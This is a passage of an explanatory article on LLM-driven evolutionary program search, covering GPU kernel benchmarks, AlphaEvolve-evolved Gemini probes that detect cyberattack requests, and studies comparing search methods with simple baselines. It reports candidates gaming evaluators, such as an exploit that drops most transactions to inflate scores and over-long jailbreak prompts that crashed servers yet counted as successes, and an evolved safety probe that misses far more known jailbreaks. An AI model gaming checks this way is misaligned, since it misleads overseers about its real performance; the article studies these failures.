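2. A complete AI model runs with the new kernel, and its accuracy on a standard benchmark must not fall.
3. A separate program sends requests to the model and measures how long it takes to produce the first token (a word or part of a word) and each later one. A kernel passes if both speeds are at least 98% of those with the developers' kernel.

These tests make it hard to hide work from the timer, which runs until the model's response arrives. Work on a second GPU stream either adds to the measured time or is unfinished when the next step needs it, which makes the response wrong.

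Returning a stored answer also fails, because the model calls the kernel thousands of times with changing inputs and uses each output in later calculations. Old answers soon reduce the model's accuracy. The accuracy test, like the clock, runs in a separate process that the kernel can't reach. An error that appears only on rare inputs could still go undetected if the benchmark doesn't contain those inputs.

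The researchers tested four models, one of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 155 attempts.

| Task | Attempts | Passed all unit tests | Succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up an existing kernel | 65 | 37 (57%) | 15 (23%) |
| Fix or extend an existing kernel | 35 | 19 (54%) | 11 (31%) |
| Write a new kernel | 55 | 11 (20%) | 3 (5%) |
| All tasks | 155 | 67 (43%) | 29 (19%) |

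More than half of the kernels that passed the unit tests made the model less accurate or too slow. The kernels that passed also brought no clear gain in speed, with an average speedup of 1.06 for the first token and 0.96 for later ones. The 1.06 depends on GPT-5.4, which averaged 1.375 on a small number of tasks. The other LLMs averaged 0.98.

One kernel split a long sum into parts, added them in whatever order the GPU finished them, and rounded them differently from the developers' version. Each output was only slightly different, and the kernel passed every unit test. But the differences accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of tokens, and the model's score on a set of school math problems fell. Another kernel was slow because it calculated a penalty even for requests that didn't use one.

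About 65% of the attempts that failed the unit tests contained ordinary programming mistakes that broke the rules of the Triton language, such as calls to functions that don't exist.

These results are better evidence of the weakness of unit tests than of the quality of the best kernels a search can find. The kernels were not the winners of long searches, and the newest model dates from March 2026. The baseline was also demanding, because the LLMs had to match kernels that experienced developers had written and reviewed.

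### Monitoring probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, AlphaEvolve improved probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but by less than its search scores suggested. It started from an attention probe, which gives some parts of a request more weight than others, and evaluated about 2,500 designs. For each design they compared, the researchers trained 100 versions with different random seeds, kept the one with the lowest error on validation data, and measured its error on separate test data.

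| Measure on the test data | Starting design | Evolved design | Researchers' own design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% | 2.64% |
| Missed attacks in very long inputs | 87.88% | 4.76% | 3.03% |
| Missed attacks that used known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 11.28% | 2.41% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary inputs | 0.0% | 1.72% | 1.23% |

The evolved design reduced the overall error by more than a quarter. It fell short of its search scores, which the researchers attribute to noise, since some seeds happen to do well on the validation data. The test data also deliberately differed from the validation data, which could explain part of the shortfall.

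Jailbreaks reword a request to get past a model's safeguards. The search score did not include them. Although the evolved design's overall error was lower, it missed almost five times as many known jailbreaks as the starting design. A design from earlier in the search missed 42%.

The evolved design was also no better than the one the researchers had developed themselves. When they resampled their results, their own design did better in 51% of the comparisons. They used their own design for their further experiments. The study's findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

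The researchers also had AlphaEvolve search for prompts that produce new jailbreaks for testing the probes. Some early candidates scored well by making the jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers, because the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. The researchers changed the evaluator to count it as a failure.

### Does the search method deserve the credit?

A program can work well in practice even if the evolutionary search contributed little to finding it. The gain may come from asking an LLM for many programs, from how people set up the problem, or from reporting only the best of many runs.

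*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, with two simpler methods. Independent sampling gives the LLM the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. In sequential sampling, later prompts also contain randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores.

Each method had a budget of $20 in LLM fees for each of nine mathematical problems on which Google had tested AlphaEvolve. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. Each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems.

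This is good evidence against assuming that a complex search is better, but it doesn't show that evolution is useless. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Both simple methods fitted 438 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. In Google DeepMind's experiments on this problem and on matrix multiplication, results were worse when the LLM always started from the same initial program instead of building on earlier ones.

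The set-up can matter more than the choice of method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the center. All three runs with this prompt reached the system's best published result, but only one of three did with a prompt that contained few hints. If one system in a comparison gets better hints, its search method can therefore look better than it is.

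Gideoni and colleagues found an even clearer effect when they changed a problem's formulation. For the problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, AlphaEvolve had lowered the upper bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the study matched it. After the researchers rewrote the problem to be easier to optimize and to allow more kinds of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

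People usually choose and formulate the problems. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve first set records, and they advised Google on how to formulate them.

Noisy scores can also make a search method look better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design programs that combine LLM calls to answer competition math questions. The winning programs' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on the following year's questions, while the accuracy of asking the model several times and taking the most common answer fell by about 5. The new questions were probably harder, but luck had also raised the winning programs' original scores. Their accuracy on the original questions was lower when the researchers evaluated them ten times instead of three. Retesting only the top 20% of candidates helped the researchers choose a better program,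 at about half the cost of testing every candidate more thoroughly.

The number of runs can even change which method appears best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 candidates per run. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs. The table shows the average score of a single run and the best score from all 40 runs on the task of sending data between cloud services cheaply. Higher scores are better.

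| Method | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX ranks last of the three methods with one run and first with 40. Any of the three could rank first in a paper that used the best of 40 runs for its own method and a typical single run for the others.

On the transaction scheduling task, the exploit that leaves out nearly all the transactions also affected the ranking. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run, 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. But two of its 40 runs ended with the exploit. If both scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900. In that case, the two exploits moved AdaEvolve from last place to first. OpenEvolve's best program, which scored 4,973, also left out about 45 of the 300 transactions. Oved and colleagues kept these scores in their main results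 so that others could compare them with scores from earlier papers, which used the same flawed evaluator.
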